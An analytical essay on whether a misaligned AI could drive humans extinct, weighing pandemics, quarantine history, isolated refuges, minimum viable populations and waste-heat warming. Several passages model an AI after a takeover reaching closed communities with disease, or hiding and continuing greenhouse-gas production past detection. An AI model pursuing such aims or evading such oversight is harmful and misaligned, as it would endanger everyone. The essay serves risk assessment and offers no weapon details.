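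To cause extinction, a disease would have to infect and kill practically everyone. When doctors first identified AIDS in the early 1980s, nearly everyone they diagnosed died, half of them within about a year, but most of the world never caught the virus. The 1918 influenza infected about a third of humanity, according to *How effective were Australian Quarantine Stations in mitigating transmission aboard ships*, but the death tolls in the table imply that it killed only between 3% and 15% of the people it infected. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it very unlikely that a natural pandemic would be the main cause of human extinction, and knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way this could happen.

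### Places that kept a pandemic out

During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the US governor of American Samoa made everyone on arriving ships wait five days before landing. Influenza did not get in while this rule lasted, and when it arrived in 1920, the territory of about 8,000 people recorded no deaths from it. Neighbouring Western Samoa lost between 19% and 22% of its population, the highest death rate of any country or territory in the pandemic.

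McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008), in *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions*, compared 11 places, including Australia. The four with strict quarantine all delayed influenza or kept it out, and had lower death rates. Fiji and Tahiti let some passengers land without quarantine, and the disease got in. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of quarantine on death rates from differences in poverty, crowding and earlier immunity. But they doubted that remoteness explained the delays, because the pandemic reached nearly every other remote island in the region. The only places in the South Pacific where they found no reported arrival by 1922 were two outlying island groups in Fiji.

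Most countries that quarantined ships in 1918 failed to keep influenza out. Some acted after the virus had arrived, and in others infected travellers got past the controls, according to *Back to the Future*, a review of lessons from that pandemic. Quarantine did work in some places that were not islands. Eight communities in Alaska reported no deaths from influenza or pneumonia in the first wave, according to *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA*, even though sled roads, trails and railways connected them to places with outbreaks. They restricted travel and posted armed guards on the trails for between two weeks and almost four months. The largest was Fairbanks, which had about 3,500 people. *Nonpharmaceutical Influenza Mitigation Strategies, US Communities* (Markel, Stern and colleagues, 2006) identifies several other small American communities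 that may have kept the virus out.

Air travel has since made isolation harder. By 2009 commercial airlines flew to every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, and *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* concluded that timely quarantine was now unrealistic for most of them. That proved too pessimistic during COVID-19. Several Pacific countries closed their borders and had no local transmission for the first two years, and by July 2022 the virus was still not spreading widely in two of the region's countries and territories, according to *Expert perspectives on priorities for supporting health security in the Pacific region*. Tokelau, which has fewer than 2,000 people on three atolls, reported its first cases in December 2022. The virus did not reach all three atolls until the following July, and nobody there died of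 it.

Closed borders protected people from COVID-19 more than distance did. The virus reached a Chilean base in Antarctica in December 2020, two years before it reached Tokelau, which had closed its borders.

The virus reached nearly all of these places in the end, but many of them had vaccinated most of their people before they let visitors back in. *COVID-19 in the US-affiliated Pacific Islands* describes how delay also gave health services time to prepare. These places were reopening to a disease that was likely to kill few of their people. A community facing near-certain death would have much more reason to stay closed, if it could feed itself.

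Larger countries closed their borders too. Boyd and colleagues had data for 192 countries, and 159 of them (83%) banned arrivals from every region or shut their borders completely at some point in 2020 or 2021. Half of the 192 kept this up for more than four months. Island countries had about 65 more deaths than expected per 100,000 people over the two years, compared with about 194 in other countries. Five governments explicitly tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it, and as a group their countries had slightly fewer deaths than in normal times.

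These are correlations, and some of the difference probably reflects better government. Longer closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not elsewhere, and the link weakened when the researchers controlled for corruption. Still, most of the world's governments closed their borders within two years against a disease that the great majority of infected people survived. This supports the dispersal argument's premise that people would notice a danger and isolate themselves.

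Nobody was trying to spread these viruses to the places they had missed. American Samoa had to keep out only infected travellers who arrived by chance. A misaligned AI that wanted everyone dead would have a reason to make sure the disease reached closed communities, and after a takeover nobody could count on governments to close borders or give warnings. The success of past quarantines is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well isolation would work against such an AI.

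### Diseases that have wiped out animals

Disease has driven other species to extinction, though not often. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, cite a count that attributes 31 of 833 known extinctions of animals and plants (3.7%) to disease. They think the true share is higher, because extinct species leave little evidence of what killed them.

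The worst known case of a disease causing extinctions is a fungal skin infection of frogs and other amphibians. People spread the fungus around the world by trading live animals, and it has wiped out more than 70 species and endangered about 500 others. This shows that a disease can cause extinctions on several continents at once. But each of those species was far less numerous and widespread than humans are, and some of the endangered ones now show signs of recovery.

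There are very few known examples of disease driving a mammal species extinct. Two species of rat lived only on Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, and both apparently died out within a decade of black rats arriving in 1899. In *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island*, Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008) found a parasite's DNA in museum specimens of native rats collected after the black rats arrived, but not in earlier specimens. This is strong circumstantial evidence that disease caused the extinctions, but nobody can now test whether the parasite would have killed the native rats.

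A disease usually dies out before its host species does. As hosts die, the remaining ones meet less often, until each case infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak ends with some hosts still alive. Most exceptions involve a second species that carries the disease without suffering much and keeps infecting the vulnerable one. Some amphibians spread the frog fungus this way. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, a 2006 paper about a contagious cancer in Tasmanian devils, reported no known case of a disease confined to one species driving that species to extinction. It noted that this is possible in theory, because some diseases don't spread more slowly as their hosts become scarce. Chance events can also wipe out a population that disease has made very small.

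Many of the species that disease has wiped out lived on islands, in small populations that could not move elsewhere, whereas humans number more than eight billion and live in almost every climate. Unlike frogs, humans can also work out what is killing them and avoid it. But they travel much more than other animals, and the frog fungus spread around the world only because people moved it.

Some animals have survived in places a disease couldn't reach. At least a dozen species of Hawaiian land birds disappeared around 1900, at about the time malaria appeared in the islands' birds. Several others survive only high in the mountains, where it is too cold for the disease to spread.

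Isolation protects people well while it lasts, so very isolated communities might have a similar advantage. But if a disease does reach them, they may fare worse than everyone else, because they have been exposed to fewer diseases and tend to have less immunity. According to *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century*, measles killed up to a quarter of the population of some Pacific islands when it first arrived in the nineteenth century. So many adults fell ill at once that few were left to care for the sick.

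### RAND's verdict

Vermeer's team at RAND would not rule out extinction by disease, but it also saw communities that had cut themselves off as the main obstacle. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that the team believed an AI could in principle overcome the limits on how deadly and widespread natural diseases are, but would still have to "infect or otherwise exterminate" those communities.

The phrase "or otherwise exterminate" is a substantial concession to the dispersal argument. If an AI had to kill the last communities by some other means, the pandemic would have caused a collapse but not the extinction itself. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly thinks that disease is most likely to contribute to extinction together with other causes, as it has in many animals.

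Vermeer writes that communities would "inevitably" isolate themselves. Some certainly would, but judging by the 1918 influenza pandemic, many would try too late or do it badly. The species would survive if even a few succeeded, as long as those few were large enough and well enough supplied to last.

All of this assumes a disease that spreads through contact between people. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria, which are synthetic organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. They warned that these bacteria might spread through the environment and infect people who had no contact with anyone infected. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports this as a warning about what such organisms might do if anyone made them, so it is a reason for caution, not evidence that they could kill everyone.

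### Ord's estimate and Thorstad's reply

The best-known estimate of the danger is in the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. An existential catastrophe includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, so the chance of extinction alone would be lower. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts Ord's 1 in 30 with an earlier paper that called the likelihood of extinction from a biological weapon "extremely low" but did not rule it out. Some of that disagreement may arise because Ord's figure covers more than extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* gives other researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction within a century, which run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, too wide a range to reveal much about the true risk.

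Ord's low estimate for natural pandemics rests mainly on the fossil record. Humans and similar species have lasted so long that natural causes can't have had more than about a one in a thousand chance of wiping them out each century. This argument doesn't apply to engineered diseases, which have no such record. Ord worries about them because biotechnology is improving quickly, dangerous germs have escaped from secure laboratories, and governments have run large biological weapons programmes. Ord also fears that as the technology becomes cheaper, the people able to use it will include some who want to kill on an enormous scale.

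David Thorstad (2023), also a philosopher, accepts most of these facts in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* but denies that they support the 1 in 30 estimate. He points to a thousand-page report on risky laboratory research, commissioned by the US government, in which the largest death toll considered was 80 million, or about 1% of humanity. Ord describes a Soviet weapons programme with 9,000 scientists, but Thorstad cites an expert who concluded that in 20 years it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Thorstad also argues that evidence that a few people would like to kill everyone doesn't show that technology will enable them to do it.

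Thorstad is right that Ord's argument has a gap: more accidents and more people with dangerous skills would make a terrible pandemic more likely, but neither explains how the disease would get into a town with armed guards on the trails. Thorstad's objections about means and reach still apply to a misaligned AI, but the objection about motives matters less here because we are assuming the AI has the motive.

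Parts of Thorstad's reply are weaker. He argues that even 1 in 10,000 is too high for natural pandemics because nobody would expect an existential catastrophe from 10,000 repeats of COVID-19. Steven Byrnes seems right to object, in the comments, that the relevant comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of which could be far deadlier. Other readers complained that Thorstad's claim about what most experts believe relied on a handful of researchers.

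One reason the public case for high estimates looks thin is that many people who hold them won't describe the threat in detail, for fear of helping someone carry it out. Thorstad complains of having had a hard time getting them to explain exactly what the threat is. Withholding the details is responsible, but it means outsiders can't check the estimates. The silence isn't evidence of a hidden argument, and it doesn't show that the risk is negligible.

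### What AI changes

Assessments of AI's effect on biological risk have become more pessimistic since 2024. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) reviewed the published studies and found many of them speculative or weak in their methods. The literature suggested that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, but those models are now long out of date. By April 2025, an OpenAI model had matched a group of top virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most experts in one survey hadn't expected this until after 2030.

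Official assessments have moved in the same direction. The International AI Safety Report, which some thirty governments back, noted in its January 2025 edition that one leading company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from low to medium. The second edition, in February 2026, reported that several companies had since added extra safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. It remained uncertain how much such help increased the danger in practice, since making a weapon takes more than knowledge.

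Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the evidence for the most serious warnings as limited, partly because no attack on that scale has happened. It discusses the fear of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could give many people "an easy way to kill millions". Killing millions is far short of killing everyone, but Amodei's worry is reasonable, and society has good reason to prevent such attacks whether or not anyone could make them cause extinction.

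These tests measure whether a model can help someone with a difficult task. They don't measure how far a disease would spread once governments had closed their borders, or whether it would reach an island that had stopped receiving ships. A model could pass them all without adding to the evidence that a pandemic could reach all of humanity. Such evidence would have to show how isolation fails everywhere at once, and the published assessments don't show this.

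A superintelligence might be able to do much more than help a novice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and lists new biological weapons among the resulting dangers. The same progress could bring faster vaccines and better ways of detecting outbreaks, if people could still use them. The paper also expects slower progress wherever long or expensive experiments are needed, such as in drug development. That might hold back both attack and defence. But people can shut a harbour or block a road without any new technology, as Alaskans did in 1918.

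## Isolated populations and the number of survivors a species needs

A community that closes its harbour in time still has to feed itself and raise children, perhaps for centuries. A refuge is a place whose isolation or supplies could let people outlast a global catastrophe. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) stress in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* that a refuge needs to be self-sufficient as well as isolated. Many of the obvious candidates, such as polar stations and ships, are isolated but not self-sufficient.

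### How isolated the most isolated people are

Uncontacted peoples come closest to having both. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 groups in ten countries who avoid outsiders and have no lasting relationship with them. The groups range from a few people to about 750. Even if every group had 750 people, they would total less than 150,000, and the true figure must be far lower. They raise children and live off their own land, so the collapse of the world's industry would do them very little harm.

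"Uncontacted" peoples are not completely isolated. Some meet or raid their neighbours, and most have metal tools they traded for, took or found. ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026) reports that about 20 members of an isolated people approached a government team in November 2026 and apparently asked for yams. Such meetings can be deadly because they can spread disease, which typically kills more than 80% of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon. Survival International fears that logging, mining and other intrusions could wipe out almost half of the uncontacted groups within ten years.

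Small remote islands vary in how well they could cope without imports. Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, has roughly 240 people, no airport and only occasional ships. The islanders grow potatoes, keep livestock and fish, and their community survived the decade before 1919, when hardly any ships called. But like most islanders, they now rely on imported fuel, medicine and machinery. Losing these would make their lives harder and shorter, but wouldn't necessarily wipe out the community. An atoll with poor soil and a growing dependence on imported food would fare worse.

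Antarctica is a poor refuge because it has few people, and almost all of them are adults on temporary postings, living on food and fuel from elsewhere. It has about 5,000 people in summer and 1,100 in winter, and no Indigenous population, according to Badertscher (2025), in *Antarctica*. The Australian Antarctic Program has around 80 people at its four stations in winter. A winter crew might outlast a short disaster because nobody could reach it, but it would then have to leave before its stores ran out.

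Far more people work at sea. BIMCO (2026), a shipping association, estimates that 2.57 million seafarers serve 85,148 merchant ships, though many are on leave at any one time, so fewer are at sea. Ships carry food for weeks or months, so a crew could survive an outbreak on land. But a crew could hardly found a population by itself, because only a little over 1% of seafarers were women, according to the 2021 edition of the same survey. It might do more good by carrying people and supplies between communities that would otherwise never meet.

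The dispersal argument depends less on these groups than it may seem to. In a 2020 study of the aftermath of civilizational collapse, Luisa Rodriguez estimated that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers. Few of them are isolated, so a pandemic could reach them, but many already know how to live without a power grid or a supermarket.

### Islands that could feed themselves

Two New Zealand researchers, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, have looked for whole countries that could serve as refuges. For a catastrophe that blocks sunlight, such as a nuclear winter, Boyd and Wilson began with food. They took each island nation's present food production, reduced it by the crop losses that Xia's team had modelled, and asked whether at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day remained. Of the 38 island nations in the data, five passed in the worst case, with 150 million tonnes of soot:

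| Country | Kilocalories per person per day | Extra people it could feed |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 2,939 | 231,000 |

These are the researchers' preliminary figures, and peer review changed some of them slightly. They also depend on uncertain assumptions about soot. If less soot rose than Xia's team assumed, more countries would pass.

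Boyd and Wilson then compared islands on 13 measures of resilience, including energy, infrastructure, manufacturing, political stability and health security. Australia ranked best on average, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. The same three countries lead their list of refuges from a pandemic. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* combines 14 indices into a score between 0 and 1, and gives Australia 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58.

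Even the leading candidates have serious weaknesses. New Zealand grows far more food than it needs, and the milk powder it exports could alone supply about 90% of its people's calories in a severe nuclear winter. But farmers need fuel and spare parts to harvest food and move it to the cities, and the country produces only 76% of the energy it uses. If trade stopped, Boyd and Wilson think New Zealand could revert to something like eighteenth-century farming. They admit that earlier work on refuges, including their own, may have paid too little attention to trade. Their earlier paper *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) also left open how fast each country could close its borders, and whether a large island within a country, such as Tasmania, might make a better refuge than the whole country.

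Most of these weaknesses threaten technology more than life. Boyd and Wilson wanted to know which societies could help to restart an industrial civilization, so one of their measures is the share of people who use the internet, which has little to do with whether anyone will be alive in a thousand years. Vanuatu, with about 300,000 people, and the Solomon Islands, with about 700,000, have much less industry to lose, and either could keep the species going if its people had enough food. Boyd and Wilson think extinction from a loss of sunlight is unlikely.

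### The smallest population that could last

A minimum viable population is the smallest group with a good chance of lasting for many generations. Its size depends on the chance and time span chosen. In 1981 the ecologist Mark Shaffer suggested a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years, but other researchers have used shorter periods or accepted more risk.

Inbreeding is one reason that small groups die out. Everyone in a small group soon becomes related, so children are more likely to inherit the same harmful gene from both parents. Geneticists work with the effective population size, *N*ₑ, which is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose genetic diversity at the same rate as the real one. It is usually well below the number of people alive, because some are too young or too old to have children and others have unusually many. After *t* generations, the share of diversity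 lost is

1 − (1 − 1/(2*N*ₑ))^*t*.

A group with an effective size of 50 loses 1% of its genetic diversity each generation, about 10% over ten generations and 63% over a hundred. With an effective size of 500, it loses only about 10% over a hundred generations. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed rough minimums of 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep enough diversity to adapt in the long term. Some later researchers think both should be doubled.

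Chance also matters more in a small group. If four children grow up in a band of ten, there is one chance in eight that they are all of the same sex. With twenty children, the chance is about one in 500,000. A bad harvest, an infection or a feud can end a band that has no genetic problems. Fewer than thirty people settled on Pitcairn Island in 1790 after the mutiny on the *Bounty*. Within two decades, all but one of the men were dead or gone, several of them murdered. Yet the community had nearly 200 members by 1856. The larger Norse settlements in Greenland, which had a few thousand people at their height, disappeared after more than four centuries, though some of the last inhabitants may have left.

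Published estimates for humans range from the low hundreds to the tens of thousands. Rodriguez uses a range of 100 to 1,000, assuming a reasonable balance of the sexes. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she suggested that as few as 300 survivors might restore the population. The anthropologist John Moore calculated in 2002 that about 160 people could crew a spaceship for 200 years. For a voyage of only 150 years, the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended starting with 14,000 to 44,000 people.

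Smith's number is about a hundred times Moore's, and the length of the voyage can't explain the difference because Smith's is shorter. Moore was mainly asking whether everyone could find a partner who wasn't a close relative. Smith wanted the travellers to arrive in good health, with most of humanity's genetic diversity and enough people to recover from a disaster on the way. Moore's standard is closer to the right one for extinction, since a population can survive while unhealthy and inbred. But survivors on a ruined Earth would face more disasters than Moore's crew, and for much longer than 200 years.

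Vermeer's figure of a few thousand, given in Scientific American without a derivation, lies between these estimates and is roughly what Franklin's long-term rule implies. An effective size of 500 takes 1,500 people if a third of the population counts towards it, and 5,000 if only a tenth does, as in many wild animals. In a 2007 review of estimates for 212 species, Lochran Traill and colleagues found a median of about 4,200 individuals. Humans differ from most of those species in ways that should help, such as storing food and arranging marriages between distant groups.

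Rodriguez points out that a population can survive after falling below the minimum. Roughly ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, and although they have higher rates of several inherited diseases, their numbers grew quickly. This is good evidence that a few hundred founders can carry enough genetic diversity, but much weaker evidence that a few hundred survivors could manage alone, because those founders lived among millions of other people, in working economies.

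### A bottleneck that may not have happened

Our ancestors may have survived for a long time in numbers this low. In 2023 Wangjie Hu and colleagues reported in *Science* that the human lineage shrank to about 1,280 breeding individuals some 930,000 years ago and stayed near that level for about 117,000 years. They inferred this from the genomes of 3,154 living people. Mutations build up over time and spread differently through large and small populations, so patterns in present-day DNA can be used to estimate how many ancestors there were.

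Other researchers soon disputed the result. The signal was clear in African genomes but not in genomes from elsewhere, which is odd because everyone alive today shares ancestors from that period. Nick Ashton and Chris Stringer noted that archaeologists have found signs of early humans from around that time in several parts of the world, although those humans may have belonged to other lineages. In later reanalyses, Trevor Cousins and Arun Durvasula found that a history without the crash explained the data at least as well, and Yun Deng, Rasmus Nielsen and Yun Song concluded that the apparent crash was probably a product of the statistical method.

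According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, newer evidence also makes it unlikely that the eruption of the Toba supervolcano 74,000 years ago came close to wiping out humanity, although scientists once thought it had.

If the older bottleneck was real, it is the best available evidence that a population of this size can last, because it continued for 117,000 years, or more than 4,000 generations. But it is only one case, and a biased one, because groups of that size that died out left no descendants to study. Those ancestors were also skilled at living off the land, which most survivors of a modern catastrophe would have to learn. If the bottleneck wasn't real, the case for a low minimum is only slightly weaker, because the lower estimates came first and didn't rely on it.

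### 800,000 people, together or apart

A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people. That is far more than any of these minimums, but whether it is enough depends on where the survivors are.

If all the survivors live in one region, inbreeding is no danger, and people can trade, specialise and find partners. But they also share the same weather, infections and wars. A 5% chance of a regional disaster that kills everyone there is therefore a 5% chance of human extinction.

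Now suppose they live in 16,000 groups of fifty, spread evenly over the world's land outside Antarctica. No regional disaster can reach them all. Even if each group has a 99% chance of dying out, independently of the others, about 160 groups should survive, and the chance that none does is negligible. But those 160 groups contain only 8,000 people, and each is about 900 kilometres from its nearest neighbours, often across an ocean. If its effective population size is 25, an isolated group of fifty loses about 18% of its genetic diversity in ten generations. Its average member would then be almost three times as inbred as a child of first cousins.

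So the scattered groups are almost certain to leave someone alive after the first generation, while the population in the single region has a much better chance of growing again if it escapes disaster. The scattered groups could have both advantages if they met early. They start only about 90 kilometres apart, and ten of them, spread over an area about 290 kilometres across, could gather to form a community of 500.

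Several large populations far apart would be better still. With eight regions of 100,000 people, each facing an independent 5% risk, the chance of losing them all is about one in 26 billion. The real risk would be higher, because some dangers would affect all eight. But the comparison shows why a few countries like those on Boyd and Wilson's list could matter more to the species' survival than thousands of tiny bands.

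### Why collapse would probably not finish the job

Rodriguez asks whether the collapse of civilization would lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation. If half of humanity died but roads, buildings and the climate were unharmed, she thinks extinction would be exceedingly unlikely. If 90% died, with extensive damage and a nuclear winter, she thinks it would be very unlikely. Even if 99.99% died after a war fought with both nuclear and biological weapons, she thinks it would be fairly unlikely.

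Much of her argument depends on what she calls the grace period, when survivors could live on what the dead had left behind. Even if the catastrophe destroyed 55% of supplies, the scarcest of them would in theory last 800,000 people 50 years. In practice, food, fuel and medicine would spoil long before people used them up. She expects survivors to have at least a decade to learn to farm, fish and hunt, and any nuclear winter would be ending by then.

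Learning might be harder than that. Rodriguez describes the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 well-equipped men died in the Arctic because they lacked the skills the Inuit had used to live there for generations. She replies that today's survivors would include people who already farm, and would have libraries. When she searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that would have saved several lost expeditions, she found almost all of it. That is encouraging, but the farmers are a much better reason for confidence than the books, because someone who has read how to hunt a seal may still be unable to catch one.

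Her other main reason is that survivors would live in many separate groups. The table shows the chance that 800,000 people would go extinct if every group had the same, independent chance of dying out. It combines Rodriguez's figures with a few calculated the same way.

| Groups | Each has a 99% chance of dying out | 90% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 0.03% | almost zero | almost zero |
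| 80 groups of 10,000 | 45% | 0.02% | almost zero |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 92% | 43% | 17% |

Rodriguez thinks the highest reasonable chance of failure is 90% for a group of 10,000 and 80% for a group of 100,000. On those assumptions, the chance of extinction is about 0.02% if the survivors are in groups of 10,000 and 17% if they are in groups of 100,000. The extinction risk is higher with larger groups only because there are fewer of them and she assigns each a high chance of failure. The actual chance of failure for 100,000 people with farmland and a decade's supplies may well be far below 80%.

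Every figure in the table assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others'. Rodriguez acknowledges that the more their fates are linked, the more her calculations understate the danger. A nuclear winter would affect everyone to some degree. It might also drive survivors into the few places where crops still grew, and she thinks a single disaster could more plausibly kill them all if they were crowded into one small area.

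Rodriguez puts the minimum at 100 to 1,000 people, but she guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without damage to the climate or infrastructure. Vermeer's few thousand people would fall below that range. The two views are compatible if Vermeer's few thousand live together on good land, while Rodriguez's 8,000 are scattered strangers. The number of people who must live through a catastrophe may therefore be many times larger than the number a settled population needs to last.

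She calls the work a first step, and she spent very little time on some parts of it. The question of whether scattered groups would find each other took her about an hour. The broad conclusion is still convincing for the two milder cases. Hundreds of millions or billions of people would survive in those, so nearly all of her guesses could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. The case with 800,000 survivors leaves much less room for error.

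### If the danger does not end

Rodriguez's argument concerns a catastrophe that happens once and then stops, and she explicitly leaves out a second one, whether soon after the first or much later. Soot settles, an epidemic runs out of people to infect, and survivors can use the grace period to recover. Her argument therefore applies well to an AI that brings down civilization and then fails because it still needed human workers, but not to an AI that remains in control.

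If something destroyed a tenth of the surviving groups every year, the 16,000 scattered groups would be reduced to fewer than one, on average, after 92 years. Survivors could not make up such losses by having more children, since even the fastest-growing human populations grow by only about 4% a year. Starting with ten times as many groups would delay the end by only about 22 years. When a danger lasts, survival therefore depends much more on whether the losses ever stop than on how many people live through the first disaster.

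A lasting danger would also undermine Rodriguez's assumption that groups would seek each other out because larger communities bring obvious benefits. She names prolonged avoidance, perhaps from fear of disease, as one of her main uncertainties. People still under attack would have more reason to stay apart, so more groups would remain too small to last.

An AI might not keep up such an attack, because it might have no interest in a few farmers on an island or no working machines to harm them with. But their survival would then depend on the AI's goals and its ability to keep operating, and we can't infer either from an estimate of the minimum viable population.

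## Changes to the climate that would reach everyone

A change in the temperature of the atmosphere reaches every community, including uncontacted peoples and polar crews, without anyone having to find them. A warhead or an epidemic has to arrive in each place separately, and a community can keep infected travellers out by closing its harbour.

Living far apart still gives people some protection, because climate varies from place to place. The hottest inhabited places average about 30°C over a year, and the interior of Antarctica about −50°C. People near the poles or high in the mountains could survive warming that made the tropics uninhabitable. Only an enormous change would make every place on Earth too hot for people, though a smaller one might ruin harvests nearly everywhere.

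### RAND's third scenario

Vermeer's team at RAND treated ordinary global warming and deliberate overheating as separate threats. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that an AI that sped up the warming people already cause would not drive humanity extinct, because people would look for new places to live, at the poles if necessary. The team judged only the much stronger industrial greenhouse gases to be a true extinction threat, because enough of them could leave people with nowhere to go.

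According to The Sociable, the report left an AI's role in this unclear. The team had shown that human industry could in principle make the planet uninhabitable, but not that an AI would make this more likely.

Of the obstacles the team listed, hiding the effects looks the hardest to overcome. The manufacturing would have to go on for a long time, and gases that last for centuries spread around the planet within a year or two, so they would reach every air-sampling station as well as every person. In 2018 scientists reported that someone was again releasing a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, and by 2019 the emissions had fallen sharply. That release was tiny compared with one that could overheat the planet.

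Detecting the gas helps only while governments can still close the chemical plants that make it. After a takeover, the stations might keep recording the gas with nobody able to stop its production. Detection is therefore a major obstacle for an AI working in secret, but would do very little to hinder one that already rules.

The team's view that extinction could not happen by accident is convincing for these gases, since no one would make so much of them without a reason. But industry also heats the planet as a side effect of using energy.

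### Heat from using energy

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, whether it runs a furnace, a car or a computer. The Earth can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space. Even a fusion plant with no emissions would add to it. DSHR's Blog (2026) discusses work by Nachtrieb and Smith, who call this constraint on shedding heat the Kelvin limit and list it among five limits on the growth of AI data centres.

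The heat from human energy use is negligible today. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts that use at about 180,000 terawatt-hours in 2022, an average of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts). *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) estimates that the Earth absorbs about 121,500 terawatts of sunlight, so human energy use adds about one part in 6,000 to that. It would have to grow about sixtyfold, or six doublings, to reach 1% of the absorbed sunlight.

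A warmer planet radiates more heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature measured from absolute zero. The Earth's average temperature is now about 288 kelvin, or 15°C. If industry released *H* terawatts of heat and nothing else changed, the new average would be

*T* = 288 × (1 + *H*/121,500)^(1/4).

If energy use equaled 1% of absorbed sunlight, it would add about 0.7 degrees of warming, less than fossil fuels have already caused. Balbi and Lingam, who consider damage to living things and the eventual loss of liquid water, use danger thresholds of 6 and 42 degrees. By the same equation, warming would reach these thresholds after energy use had doubled about nine and twelve times, respectively.

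| Doublings of energy use | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Time at 2% growth a year | Time if each doubling takes two years | Time if each takes one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 0.8° | 210 years | 12 years | 6 years |
| 9 | 8% | 6° | 315 years | 18 years | 9 years |
| 10 | 17% | 11° | 350 years | 20 years | 10 years |
| 11 | 34% | 22° | 385 years | 22 years | 11 years |
| 12 | 67% | 40° | 420 years | 24 years | 12 years |

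The equation probably understates the warming because it leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. Climate scientists estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps nearly four watts per square metre and eventually warms the Earth by about three degrees. If waste heat had a similar effect, an amount equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight would cause nearly two degrees of warming. Even so, including the feedbacks would mean that warming reached six degrees less than two doublings of waste heat sooner.

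Six degrees of warming would be a catastrophe, but it probably wouldn't cause human extinction. About 50 million years ago, the Earth was at least ten degrees warmer than in preindustrial times, and mammals lived in the Arctic. Naudé notes a firmer limit for people, a "wet-bulb" temperature of 35°C. In air that hot and humid, sweating no longer cools the body, and people die after about six hours. To kill everyone, heat would have to pass this limit or make it impossible to grow food, even in the coolest places. That would probably take ten to twelve doublings. People in sealed, cooled shelters might survive longer, but only while the machinery kept working.

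### From centuries to decades

Balbi and Lingam report that energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1800. At that rate it doubles every 35 years, and waste heat wouldn't threaten anyone's survival for more than three centuries. Naudé calculates that with growth of 2.3% a year, the oceans would reach boiling point in about 414 years.

An automated economy might grow much faster, because it could build its own workers. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses American data on what each industry buys from the others and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or closer to every two years without fossil fuels. Electricity would grow more slowly at first, taking about four years to double and two more to double again. If energy use followed that path and then kept doubling every two years, it would reach the six-degree mark after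 20 years and the 40-degree mark after 26.

Naudé gets a similar answer by assuming that superintelligence raises economic growth to 35% a year. Naudé gives the time until the oceans boil as 26 years in some passages and about 30 in others. The longer figure is right, because it uses the paper's assumption that energy use grows a little more slowly than the economy. Naudé also points out that people would be dead well before then.

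The most extreme forecasts involve much shorter doubling times. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, suggest that robots might eventually double in number within days or weeks. MIRI's warning that the planet could become uninhabitable within a few months depends on growth roughly this fast. Nine doublings in six months would require energy use to double every 20 days from the start. The oceans would also slow the heating. At the nine-doubling level, warming just their top hundred metres by six degrees would take nearly three years, even if no heat escaped to space. Land would warm faster, but waste heat could make the whole planet deadly within months only if industry grew far beyond nine doublings in that time.

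People would also get little early warning from rising temperatures. If energy use doubled annually, waste heat would add less than one degree in the first six years and almost forty in the next six, so people would have little time left once the heat was obvious. They could see the factories and power plants much earlier, since energy use would grow more than sixtyfold in the first six years.

### What would slow the growth

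Growth on current trends is far slower than this. DSHR's Blog projects that AI's electricity demand will match the rest of the world's by about 2050, which amounts to a single doubling in a quarter of a century. The calculations for automated industry describe what machines could do if they replaced human labour and their owners reinvested nearly everything. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that such an explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

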